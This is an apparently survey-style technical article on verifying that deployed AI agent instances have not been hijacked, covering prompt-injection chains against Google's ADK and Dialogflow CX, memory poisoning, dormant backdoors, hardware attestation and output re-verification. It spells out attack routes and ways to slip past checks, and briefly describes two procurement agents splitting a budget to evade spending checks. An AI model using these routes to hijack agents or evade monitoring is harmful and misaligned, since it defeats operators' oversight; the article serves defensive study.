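# Verifying that a deployed model instance has not been taken over by another agent

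## What it means for a model instance to be taken over

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running programs, sending messages or making purchases. Organisations often run agents in groups, where one agent hands work to another and reads the results. An instance is one running copy of a model, together with its software, the text it is working on, its stored memory and its credentials. A takeover happens when another agent, or a person acting through one, gains control of what an instance does against the wishes of those who deployed it. Verifying that this has not happened requires evidence about the instance from a source the attacker does not control. This evidence may come from the processor, records of who asked for what, or the model's outputs and internal computations.

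### The flaw in Google's agent repository

In August 2026, the security firm Pillar Security disclosed a flaw that shows how a takeover can pass the usual checks. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) reports finding it in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, a toolkit for building agents.

Google's maintainers ran two kinds of agent there. The first kind, a triage agent, dealt with the public. Whenever somebody submitted a pull request (a proposed code change, which any user of the hosting site GitHub can send in), the agent read it, labeled it and left a comment. It had no other tools. The second kind worked for the maintainers. When a maintainer addressed a comment to the agent, the text became its prompt. A gate let a comment through only if it came from the account of a project member, collaborator or author.

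The triage agent, however, posted its comments through an ordinary user account that the maintainers had made a collaborator. A stranger could therefore submit a pull request whose text led the triage agent to post a comment addressed to the privileged agent. The gate let the comment pass because a collaborator account had posted it, and nothing checked who had caused the post.

Lisichkin confirmed the chain in a replica of the project. The privileged agent's settings left out a restriction on its tools, so an attacker who steered it could run programs on the machine that hosted it and copy the access token stored there. The token let its holder edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and post approving ones under the name of GitHub's automation account, though not change the code directly. An attacker could use it to make it look as if a colleague had requested an automated review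 of a malicious pull request and the review had found nothing wrong. A maintainer who believed this might merge the change.

Shortly after the discovery, the maintainers added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed bug reports from anyone. The other wrote fixes when a trusted account asked for them, and it ran on a machine that held the bot account's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key.

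Google accepted both reports, removed the second pair of workflows and hardened the repository. It paid no reward for the first report, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change. It rated the second as less serious than it looked, because code goes through a further internal review before it reaches the codebase. Lisichkin notes that public data did not show what the bot account's token could access, so nobody outside Google could tell whether someone who stole it could have written to the main branch. Lisichkin also credits Google's existing safeguards, including human review, with preventing a compromise of the repository itself.

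Pillar describes this as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. That seems overstated, since a researcher completed the chain in a replica. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) had already documented an AI-driven bot attacking an AI code reviewer on GitHub in February, though the attack failed.

Checks of the model, the code and the account would all have passed while the privileged agent carried out a stranger's instructions. The model was the one Google had chosen, with its weights intact. The code was the maintainers' own, and the account was real, with a valid token.

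Prompt injection hijacked the triage agent. In this attack, somebody plants instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of doing its assigned task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to how agents take in text. The model generally receives the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one combined input, and nothing in that input reliably separates the two. Computer security has long called the privileged agent's type of failure a "confused deputy". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and permissions in groups of agents, describes the agent version as a case where the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

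### Four layers at which takeover can happen

An instance has several parts, and an attacker may need only one of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six: the trained model, a planning module, memory, the layer that runs tools, the interface to other agents, and the runtime that connects them. When checking an instance, it is more useful to ask what the attacker had to change. There are four possibilities: the weights, the harness and its configuration, the context and memory, or nothing in the instance, because the attacker used someone else's authority.

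Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, so replacing them replaces the model. The change may not be visible. For example, an operator might install a copy of a familiar open model that somebody has retrained to behave normally until a certain phrase appears. Chu classes such backdoors as dormant. The phrase may first appear after thousands of sessions and may never appear during testing. Chu also cites a finding by Hubinger and colleagues that standard safety training does not remove the backdoor.

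The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a takeover at this layer in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers could add snippets of Python code to a chatbot, and Google ran the snippets from all such chatbots in a customer's project in one shared environment. A person with permission to edit one chatbot could alter the code that executed all the snippets, then read live conversations and make the other chatbots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attack did not need to fool the language model. Customers could not see into the shared environment, and the logs did not record the change.

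According to The Hacker News (2026), the permission requirement limits the attackers to malicious insiders and people who have broken into a developer's account. Google finished fixing the flaw in June 2026. The company said it knew of no customer compromise, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

Configuration counts as part of the harness, since a file of standing instructions shapes an agent much as code does. In the February attack that Sharma documented, a bot submitted a change that replaced the instruction file of a project's AI code reviewer with its own instructions. The workflow loaded the new file as trusted. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the file as an attack, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. A subtler second attempt failed in the same way. Even if the reviewer had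 complied, limits on its tools would have stopped it from committing code, although it could still have posted the false approval that the bot also asked for. Comparing the file with a recorded original would have exposed the swap before the model read it.

Context is the text the model can read at a given moment, and memory is what the harness stores and brings back later. An attacker who can write to either may steer an instance whose weights and software have not been changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw of this sort, again in Google's ADK. The toolkit had a confirmation step for tools and kept the confirmations in the session history, so anyone able to insert events there could forge a confirmation and have the agent run an unauthorised tool.

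Memory also lets an attack extend across sessions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways false memories get in: the agent stores a document's contents as fact, a compromised tool returns an instruction that the harness saves, or another agent writes to a store that both agents trust. Chu explains that an audit can easily miss the attack because planting the memory looks like a normal write, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. One attack in Chu's survey used only ordinary queries and succeeded in planting its entries in memory 98.2% of the time.

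The ADK case is an attack at the layer of borrowed authority. The privileged agent received a well-formed request, through its proper channel, from an account on its list. Attackers tend to reach this layer through another one, in this case the triage agent's context. *Delegation Without Trust* lists credential theft as a separate threat. A thief who copies an agent's token and uses it elsewhere impersonates the instance without touching it, so a check on the instance will correctly find nothing wrong.

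Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another, and offers a proof. The result follows largely from the proof's assumptions that each layer has its own separate data and that the attack leaves no trace in the data the control reads. Real takeovers do leave traces at other layers. A poisoned memory, for example, will sooner or later produce an odd tool call, which a monitor on tool calls may notice. It is still true that a perfect check on the weights cannot detect a poisoned memory, and an attacker with a choice will target a layer that nobody is monitoring.

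### Prover and verifier

Computer security has established terms for how one machine convinces another that it is in good order. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the IETF, the body that maintains the internet's protocols, an Attester produces Evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the Evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party, such as a bank deciding whether to transact with another system, acts on the result. The Attester is also commonly called the prover. When a single program both appraises the evidence and decides whether to trust the instance, "verifier" covers both roles.

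An AI model is a poor prover of its own integrity because any planted instructions it has followed are still in its context when it answers questions about itself. Better evidence comes from a component that the attacker has not reached, such as the processor, a gateway that signs requests, or a log on another machine.

The verifier needs the same distance. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a set of experiments on agents that coordinate other agents, describes a run in which the verifying agent received the same poisoned content as the worker and had the same power to act on it. While checking, the verifier repeated the harmful action. A second agent watching the first adds little protection if both read from the same contaminated source.

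### The right model and the right principal

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. Chu gives the usual ranking, from highest to lowest: the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, and the environment, meaning whatever the agent reads. Prompt injection inverts this ranking because the agent obeys text from the environment as if it came from a principal. Chu calls this failure principal trust inversion and finds that it underlies every attack on the tool layer in the survey.

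Showing that the right model is running and showing that it is serving the right principal require separate evidence. Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about what it has loaded, can settle much of the first question, which is about the weights, software and machine. Even close inspection of these can't settle the second, because the answer also depends on what the principal wanted the instance to do.

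In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Li (2026) uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an instance that satisfies the first claim but fails the second. In Li's example from supercomputing, a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. Text planted in the job's log leads the agent to open project B's files. The operating system records a permitted read by a legitimate user, even though the read was not part of the agent's task.

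Li then goes through the controls that a computing centre already has. The main ones come out as follows.

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether the action began with the user's request or with planted text |
| File permissions | What the account may open | Whether the current task calls for those files |
| Usage accounting | How much computing the account used | Whether the user asked for that use |
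| Separation between users | That one user's work is isolated from another's | Redirection inside a single user's session |
| Log of the agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether it was following its task or an attacker's text |

Li's position paper has no measurements, so the table compares what the controls record and cannot show how often they fail. Every row lacks a statement of the task linked to the actions that followed from it. Systems that pass such a record from one agent to the next are the main remedy for borrowed authority.

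### Error, misalignment and persuasion

An instance can do something its deployers did not want without having been taken over. In one test in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the user wants a script made read-only, but a poisoned memory directs a subagent to make a configuration file writable by everyone on the system. Suppose a monitor sees only the change to the configuration file. The agent may have confused two files, which is ordinary error. The model may be misaligned, meaning that its trained tendencies run against its deployers' wishes, and may have loosened the permission for that reason. Or another party may have planted the instruction, as happened in the test. The change is the same in all three cases, so a verifier has to find out what caused it.

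What deployers should do next depends on whether the model is misaligned or the instance was hijacked. Starting a fresh instance with the same weights won't fix a misaligned model, because every copy will have the same tendencies. It may well remove a hijack that came from an instruction in the context, but the agent that planted the instruction may try again.

Agents can also misbehave as a group without any of them having taken over another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two procurement agents that learn to split a budget so that neither triggers its own spending check. Each agent has influenced the other's behavior, but neither has taken control, so a search for a hijacker would find none. This looks more like misalignment of the pair than takeover.

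Persuasion is harder to separate from takeover, because agents cooperate by influencing one another. For example, a reviewing agent tells a coding agent that its patch will fail on empty input, and the coding agent checks, agrees and rewrites the patch. The reviewer has changed what the coding agent does, as the deployers intended, by giving reasons relevant to the task and staying within its role. If a message instead gets the coding agent to send its credentials to a stranger, the influence doesn't work through reasons relevant to the task, and it goes beyond the sender's role.

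Many cases fall in between. If the reviewer persuades the coding agent to drop a security test because the test is slow, that may be bad advice or the first step of an attack, depending on who is steering the reviewer and what the deployers would have accepted. Li leaves open how users should state the scope of an exploratory task. Until someone does, a verifier has little to compare the agent's conduct with.

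### Measuring hijacks and measuring detection

In January 2025, the US government's CAISI published hijacking tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. Each scenario gave the agent a legitimate task and put a malicious one in the data it had to read. The testers counted a hijack whenever the agent completed the malicious task.

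The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

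That model is long out of date, and the percentages don't show how vulnerable current agents are. But the jump from 11% to 81% came from a change in the attacks alone. Results against known attacks are therefore weak evidence about an adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who learns how a defence works and adjusts its attacks accordingly.

CAISI's figures measure how often hijacks succeed, not how often anyone would notice them. A detector's true positive rate is the share of real takeovers it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every case catches every takeover but is useless. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real takeovers, also matters. When it is very low, even a detector with a small false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms.

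## Hardware attestation of weights and runtime

In hardware attestation, a server's processor hashes the software it loads, signs the hash with a key that other software cannot read, and passes the result to a verifier elsewhere. An attacker who controls the rest of the server may still be unable to tamper with this evidence. The verifier can tell whether the server started with the intended code on genuine hardware and, with some extra work, which weights it loaded. Attestation is therefore most useful against takeovers that replace the weights or alter the harness.

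### Trusted execution environments

This kind of attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that encrypts a program's memory and stops other software from reading or changing it. The TEE blocks even the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. An agent with administrator rights over the host therefore could not rewrite a model running inside the TEE, at least by ordinary means.

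Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is more convenient for language models because developers can run existing software with few changes.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover those processors too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's methods, calls NVIDIA's Confidential Computing the most mature platform for this. The survey reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Several smaller providers, including NEAR AI Cloud and Tinfoil, sell the service, and Microsoft's Azure offers it in preview.

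*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the protection works on a recent generation of chips. The GPU boots into a confidential state, and encryption covers its links to the CPU and other GPUs, so weights, prompts and generated text stay protected wherever they travel inside the server.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a model on a rented server and wants to check the server before sending it any work.

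As the hardware loads the initial contents of the TEE, it first computes a cryptographic hash of them, called the launch measurement. The hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the input changes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) states that SGX hashes the program image, while TDX and SEV-SNP hash the initial memory of the virtual machine.

The company sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number that the server must include in its report. Otherwise an attacker could save a good report on Monday, replace the software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report.

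The TEE then combines the measurement with the nonce and signs them. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the result as:

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is the chip's secret signing key and σ is the signed report. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of sk should be able to produce it.

A valid signature is of little use unless the signing key belongs to a real chip. The report therefore comes with a chain of certificates, in which each key signs the certificate for the next, starting with a root key held by the chip maker. The company follows the chain back to the root and checks that the maker has not revoked any of the certificates.

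Last, the company compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects. If the server software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, the company can build it and compute the hash itself. If the software is closed but the vendor publishes the compiled file, the company can compute the hash from that file. Otherwise it has to trust the vendor to supply the correct value.

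*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats a passing attestation report as evidence about how the system started, specifically that a real TEE started up with the approved software inside.

### Binding the weights to the report

The launch measurement usually leaves out the weights, since a server tends to read them from disk after the virtual machine has started. Imamura describes an indirect solution in which the inference server, the program that runs the model, hashes the weight file and puts the digest in the part of the report reserved for such data. The launch measurement and a log of loaded files cover the server itself, so the verifier can trust the digest because it has already checked the code that computed it. If someone had altered the server to report a false digest, the server's measurement would no longer match.

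Duddu and He built a system of this kind on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing the weights took between 58 and 65 seconds for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The system hashes the weights once at startup, then signs a statement for each answer that ties this digest to the system prompt, the input and the output. Other ways of linking an output to a model, such as re-running the computation or proving it mathematically, do not need special hardware.

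Signing adds very little time. In a question-answering application, the hardware reports added between 0.07% and 0.13% to the total time. This fell to 0.005% or less when the hardware attested once to a second key created inside the TEE, and that key signed everything afterwards. The percentages are small partly because the system also passes every answer through a slow privacy filter, which lengthens the total time. In another application, hardware attestation took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant.

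A weight digest exposes any change to the weight file, including a backdoor too subtle for testing to find, but it has to cover every file that shapes the model. Developers often customise a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the main file. A verifier that checked only the main file would miss a malicious adapter. Omega, the system presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), measures adapters along with the agent's code and the policy that limits its actions.

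Omega also links the reports from the CPU and GPU when a model runs on both. Each chip signs its own report, but two valid reports do not show that the chips are working together, since an attacker might pair an honest CPU's report with one from a GPU in another building. In Omega, the protected virtual machine first verifies the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel with it. It then requests its own report from the CPU, supplying the verifier's nonce, the hash of the GPU's report, and the hash of a newly made public key for the CPU to sign. The CPU's signature therefore covers both chips. The verifier uses the public key to agree on an encryption key with that virtual machine, so its later requests go to the machine that passed the check.

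Agents can also send each other the same evidence. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this kind of hardware protection for agents, explains that Omega combines an agent's measurements into a single identity and includes it in messages to other agents. The recipient can then check what software the sender runs before accepting work from it. This check would reveal that the sender's weights had been replaced, but not that it was following planted text.

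### Weights that outsiders may not inspect

A digest identifies a file but doesn't describe its contents. Imamura points out that when the weights are proprietary, an outsider can confirm only that "something with this digest is running". If a developer shipped a model with a backdoor and supplied its correct digest, every check would pass.

*Attestable Audit* proposes a way to test such a file without seeing it. The developer gives the weights to a separate audit program that runs in its own TEE. The program is public, so anyone can work out its expected measurement. It tests the weights, for instance on a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, and the hardware signs a certificate that ties the weight digest to the test settings and the score. If the deployed server later reports the same digest, the verifier knows that it is running the weights that were tested.

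The developer can use one certificate for any number of deployments, so it contains no nonce. The certificate stops being valid if the chip maker revokes the TEE version that issued it, and the developer then has to rerun the audit.

Imamura only sketches the case of a language model. The working prototype audits Python scripts with an off-the-shelf security scanner, a much lighter workload than testing a large model on a GPU. Imamura also acknowledges that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones, and proposes that the customer specify the tests in advance.

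A harder problem is that the certificate is only as reliable as the test. A dormant backdoor will not affect the score unless the benchmark happens to contain its trigger phrase. The audit would still help detect a later swap, because replacement weights would have a different digest and no certificate.

### Changes after launch

Requesting a new report every few minutes does not necessarily reveal later tampering, because a new report may contain an old measurement. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed launch measurement still describes the TEE's contents at the start and will not reflect any changes an attacker has since made to the program in memory.

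In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) aim to prove that an agent's answers pass through a particular open-source safety filter. Their system produces a fresh attestation report for every message a user sends, which takes about a tenth of a second. The hardware measures the filter and the code around it, which load first, but not the developer's private agent, which loads afterwards. In tests, the verifier caught all 210 simulated alterations to the filter's code, the report or the answer. However, Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the measured code could let the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the filter. The reports would still pass because the measurement would not change. One remedy they suggest is to accept only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code.

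The Dialogflow CX flaw similarly let the attacker alter code in an environment that was already running, so a measurement taken at launch would probably still have matched.

Operators can detect more changes by continuing to measure the system while it runs. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as the system opens them and adds each hash to a log. A protected register keeps a running hash of the log, so an intruder who later deletes an entry cannot make the log match the register. A verifier that receives the log with the signed report can detect a newly loaded library or a changed configuration file. It can't detect a change made directly in a running program's memory, because no file was opened.

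The server can hash the weights repeatedly to detect any change still present when the hash runs. At the speeds Duddu and He measured, hashing an 8-billion-parameter model hourly would take a little under 2% of the server's time. This would miss an attacker who swaps the weights and restores them between two checks, and an attacker who needs only a few minutes could do the damage before the next check.

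### Testing a random sample of layers

Checking a small part of the model often is another option. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, developed such a system for phones and similar devices, where the maker worries that a reseller will replace the built-in model with an unauthorised one. The standard TEE on these devices has only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, far too little for a language model. The authors enlarged it to 512 megabytes with a form of virtualisation and arranged to check a few layers at a time. (A layer is one of the successive stages of computation in a model.)

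AttestLLM checks watermarks instead of the hashes used by the systems above. Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that its outputs on certain secret inputs decode to a secret signature. While the model is in use, the TEE copies randomly chosen layers into secure memory and tests them, by default once every 100 generated tokens. If any layer gives the wrong signature, the device stops the model.

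A change can go unnoticed for many rounds when each round tests only some of the layers. Suppose an attacker has altered one layer of a 32-layer model and each round tests 2 layers. The chance that a round misses the altered layer is 1 − 2/32, or about 94%. Each round draws a new sample, so the chance that r rounds all miss it is (1 − 2/32)^r, which is about 28% after 20 rounds and 1% after 70.

The formula in *AttestLLM* covers any number of altered layers. Write L for the number of layers in the model, m for the number altered, k for the number tested in each round and r for the number of rounds. With C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that the attacker escapes is:

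P = [C(L − m, k) / C(L, k)]^r

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered layer. When m is 1, it simplifies to 1 − k/L, which gives the calculation above. The table below applies the formula to that example and to some stronger tests. The last two rows are the authors' own calculations for 10 rounds.

| Layers altered | Layers tested per round | Escapes 1 round | Escapes 10 rounds | Escapes 20 rounds | Escapes 70 rounds |
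|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 2 | 94% | 52% | 28% | 1% |
| 1 of 32 | 4 | 88% | 26% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 4 of 32 | 4 | 57% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 4 of 36 | 4 | 61% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 10-round figures that the system can detect tampering with confidence. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker alters four layers. If the attacker alters only one, the same test misses the tampering in about a quarter of 1,000-token conversations. The weakest case in the table takes 70 rounds, or 7,000 tokens, and an agent could have sent its credentials to a stranger by then.

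The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails its test. The one relevant experiment supports this, since retraining four layers of a 32-layer Llama model made exactly those four fail. A more careful attacker might look for a change that leaves the signature intact. Encrypting the test inputs and signatures is meant to prevent this, but a hash would not have this weakness.

AttestLLM adds modest overhead. Across six models, it slowed generation by 8.3% to 9.3% on average, depending on how much the weights were compressed, and raised energy use by 7.0% to 7.3%. Running the whole model inside the device's TEE instead increased generation time by 473% to 626%.

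The design is hard to carry over to AI agents because Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is honest. They rely on it and the hypervisor to confirm that the layers under test belong to the model in use, and an agent that has taken over the operating system could interfere with that confirmation. TDX and SEV-SNP instead assume that the host's operating system may be hostile. The sampling arithmetic would also hold with TDX or SEV-SNP, and a server could check the hashes of a few layers at a time instead of watermarks.

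### What the verifier has to trust

With attestation, the verifier has to trust the chip maker instead of the server's owner. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a report for software that never ran. The maker also writes the firmware that takes the measurements. When someone finds a flaw in that firmware, the maker issues an update and revokes the old version, after which reports from unpatched machines fail verification. Before the flaw is found, reports from affected machines look normal to the verifier.

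The reference values need protecting as well. If an attacker can add a hash to the approved list, a malicious build will pass every check even though the hardware works correctly. This is a realistic worry where agents help build and release software, since an agent with access to the release process might be able to change both the program and the list. A sensible precaution is to keep the list where none of the agents it applies to can change it.

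A program can match its expected hash and still have bugs. Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that physical security matters because chip designers built TEEs to stop hostile software, not attackers with physical access to the machine. Imamura cites published research in which people with such access used equipment costing under a thousand dollars to extract the signing keys of current TEE platforms, which let them forge reports. Imamura advises that nobody with a motive to cheat should host the hardware, and considers large cloud providers natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely. An agent attacking over a network lacks physical access, so the risk is greater when the person behind the agent owns the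 server.

Hardware attestation relies on digital signatures, and recent news gives some reason for caution about them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

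Nobody outside the group that knows the details can tell whether any attestation scheme is affected. If one were, an attacker might be able to forge reports without touching a chip. Operators can at least find out which signature algorithms their hardware uses and ask the manufacturer how it plans to replace them.

### Instructions the instance has read since

As the ADK case showed, an instance with the right model and the right code can still carry out an attacker's instructions, and a valid hardware report would not reveal it. To detect this kind of takeover, the verifier would have to measure the prompts and memory as well.

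The system prompt is relatively easy to check because the operator writes it in advance, so it has an expected value like any program file. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an architecture for agents that work across organisations. The architecture compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the agent if anything differs. So far it exists only as a simulation without signed reports, and it makes the comparison only once, when a request first enters the system.

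There is no approved version of a user's input to check it against, but Omega and the system by Duddu and He both include a hash of the input in the signed report. An investigator can then establish exactly which input led to which output, although the hash does not show whether the input was malicious.

Memory is harder to attest because it changes during ordinary work. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking that memory has not changed between requests. After each user request, the system hashes the agent's tool descriptions, standing instructions, transcript and notes, and sends the hash to a ledger that runs in TEEs on other machines. It computes the hash again before the next request and refuses to continue if the result differs from the latest ledger entry, since this means someone has changed the memory in between. Users who want to edit an instruction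 file themselves must approve the exact change.

The ledger has to be stored separately from the memory because an attacker may restore an old copy of the memory. The old copy is genuine, so its signatures are still valid, and any hash stored with it is rolled back too. In one experiment, a project's memory file had at first approved an outside service for code review and later barred it from seeing confidential code. The attacker restored the earlier file. All five existing defences in the experiment then let the agent send confidential code to the service, four of them in all ten trials and the fifth in seven. ElephantAgent prevented this in every trial.

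It also stopped every attempt to change a tool's description after the user had approved it, and withstood 140 attacks on its own mechanism. On coding tasks it added 2% to 7% to the running time, excluding variation in the model's response times. The agent called DeepSeek's model over the internet, so these experiments did not attest any weights. A full check would need evidence about both the weights and the runtime.

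Prompt injection gets past ElephantAgent's continuity check. When an agent opens a web page that contains planted instructions, the text enters its transcript normally, and the system records the change as legitimate. In the paper's ten tests of this attack, the transcript passed the check every time. ElephantAgent also excludes files in the agent's working folder from the check because other programs constantly rewrite them, so an attacker can alter one and wait for the agent to read it.

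In these cases, the ledger provides a reliable history to examine afterwards. Jin and colleagues gave the recorded history to another model, GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to find the first step at which suspicious instructions entered. It identified the correct step in all ten injected sessions and flagged nothing in ten clean ones. The user could then return the agent to its last clean state, but would lose any legitimate work recorded since.

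Ten clean sessions are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless sessions would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The auditing model also has to read the planted text to judge it, which exposes it to the same attack. It runs only afterwards, when the agent may already have acted.

Attestation compares what is present with what is expected, and nobody can specify in advance what a web page or an incoming email should contain, so more thorough hashing can't detect an attacker's instructions in them. A hash of the transcript can prove what the agent read and in what order, but deciding whether any of it was an attacker's instruction requires interpreting the text or looking at what the agent did next. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) takes the second approach and attests the agent's observed actions.

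## Checking that outputs came from the claimed model

Hardware attestation requires particular chips and trust in the company that made them. A verifier can instead check the computation behind an individual answer, which works on ordinary hardware. The verifier can run the model again and compare results, have the server commit to its intermediate values and test a sample of them, or require a mathematical proof of the computation. Researchers designed most of these methods for customers who suspect a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but the methods can also expose some takeovers, because an attacker who swaps the weights causes the same kind of mismatch.

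### Running the model again

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it passes the text so far through its layers. The last layer yields a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the model converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

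Generating text is slow because the model must produce each token before it can start the next. A verifier that has the finished text can process all of it in one pass, called prefill. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at three to five times.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut to check a server's work. Every 32 tokens, the server finds the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden state and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, in effect a curve through 128 points. The encoding takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

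The server sends the polynomial along with its answer. The verifier runs prefill over the prompt and answer, finds its own 128 largest numbers and compares them with the server's. The polynomial exposes some of the model's internal values, but the main loss of privacy is that the verifier has to read the whole conversation. The verifier also needs a copy of the weights.

### Why honest machines disagree

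Two machines that both run the claimed model on the same input rarely get exactly the same numbers, because computers round after each step and so the order of the steps affects the result. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

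The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software, how many GPUs share the work and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting small differences can build up and change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token. Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, which lets the verifier require an exact match. But providers often mix hardware and software, so in practice the verifier has to allow for small differences.

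TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs them least. Each number consists of an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier accepts the answer if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas of the numbers whose exponents match are close on average.

When the server used the right model and prompt, at most 28 exponents differed across the GPUs and software that Ong and colleagues tried. At least 67 differed when the server secretly added the instruction "Always praise tacos" to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it used a different model. The method produced no false positives or false negatives in these tests.

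That result is weaker than it looks because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the honest errors. They also acknowledge that small edits to a prompt and slight retraining of a model are much harder to detect. A limit of 38 allows any change that disturbs fewer than 38 exponents.

### Replaying the random choices

Matching hidden states show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a malicious server could substitute its own answer, run the genuine model over it and submit the resulting hidden states, which would match. This would save a dishonest provider little money, but a hijacker might accept the extra computation.

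Their main method, Token-DiFR, checks how the server chose each token. Models usually choose partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A verifier with the same seed can recreate those numbers. In the common sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, each token i receives the total

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, g_i is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The server picks the token with the highest total. The verifier recomputes the totals and measures how far the server's token falls short of its own top choice:

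δ = z_top − z_server

When the two agree, δ is zero. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The server sends only its text, but the verifier needs the weights, the prompt and the seed.

The verifier sets a tolerance by collecting δ from runs on trusted machines, averaging it over batches of tokens and picking a cutoff that few of those batches exceed. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression of a model's weights with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A subtler change, 8-bit compression of the stored attention data, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

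With a 1% false-positive rate, an operator who checks 10,000 honest batches a day would get about 100 false alarms daily. Loosening the cutoff would reduce false alarms, but the operator would miss more real changes.

The choice of honest machines also affects what the method can detect. When Karvonen and colleagues combined results from two types of GPU for one Qwen model, the extra variation hid a small increase in temperature and a rare fault in how the server picked tokens. The method detected both when the verifier's hardware and software matched the server's.

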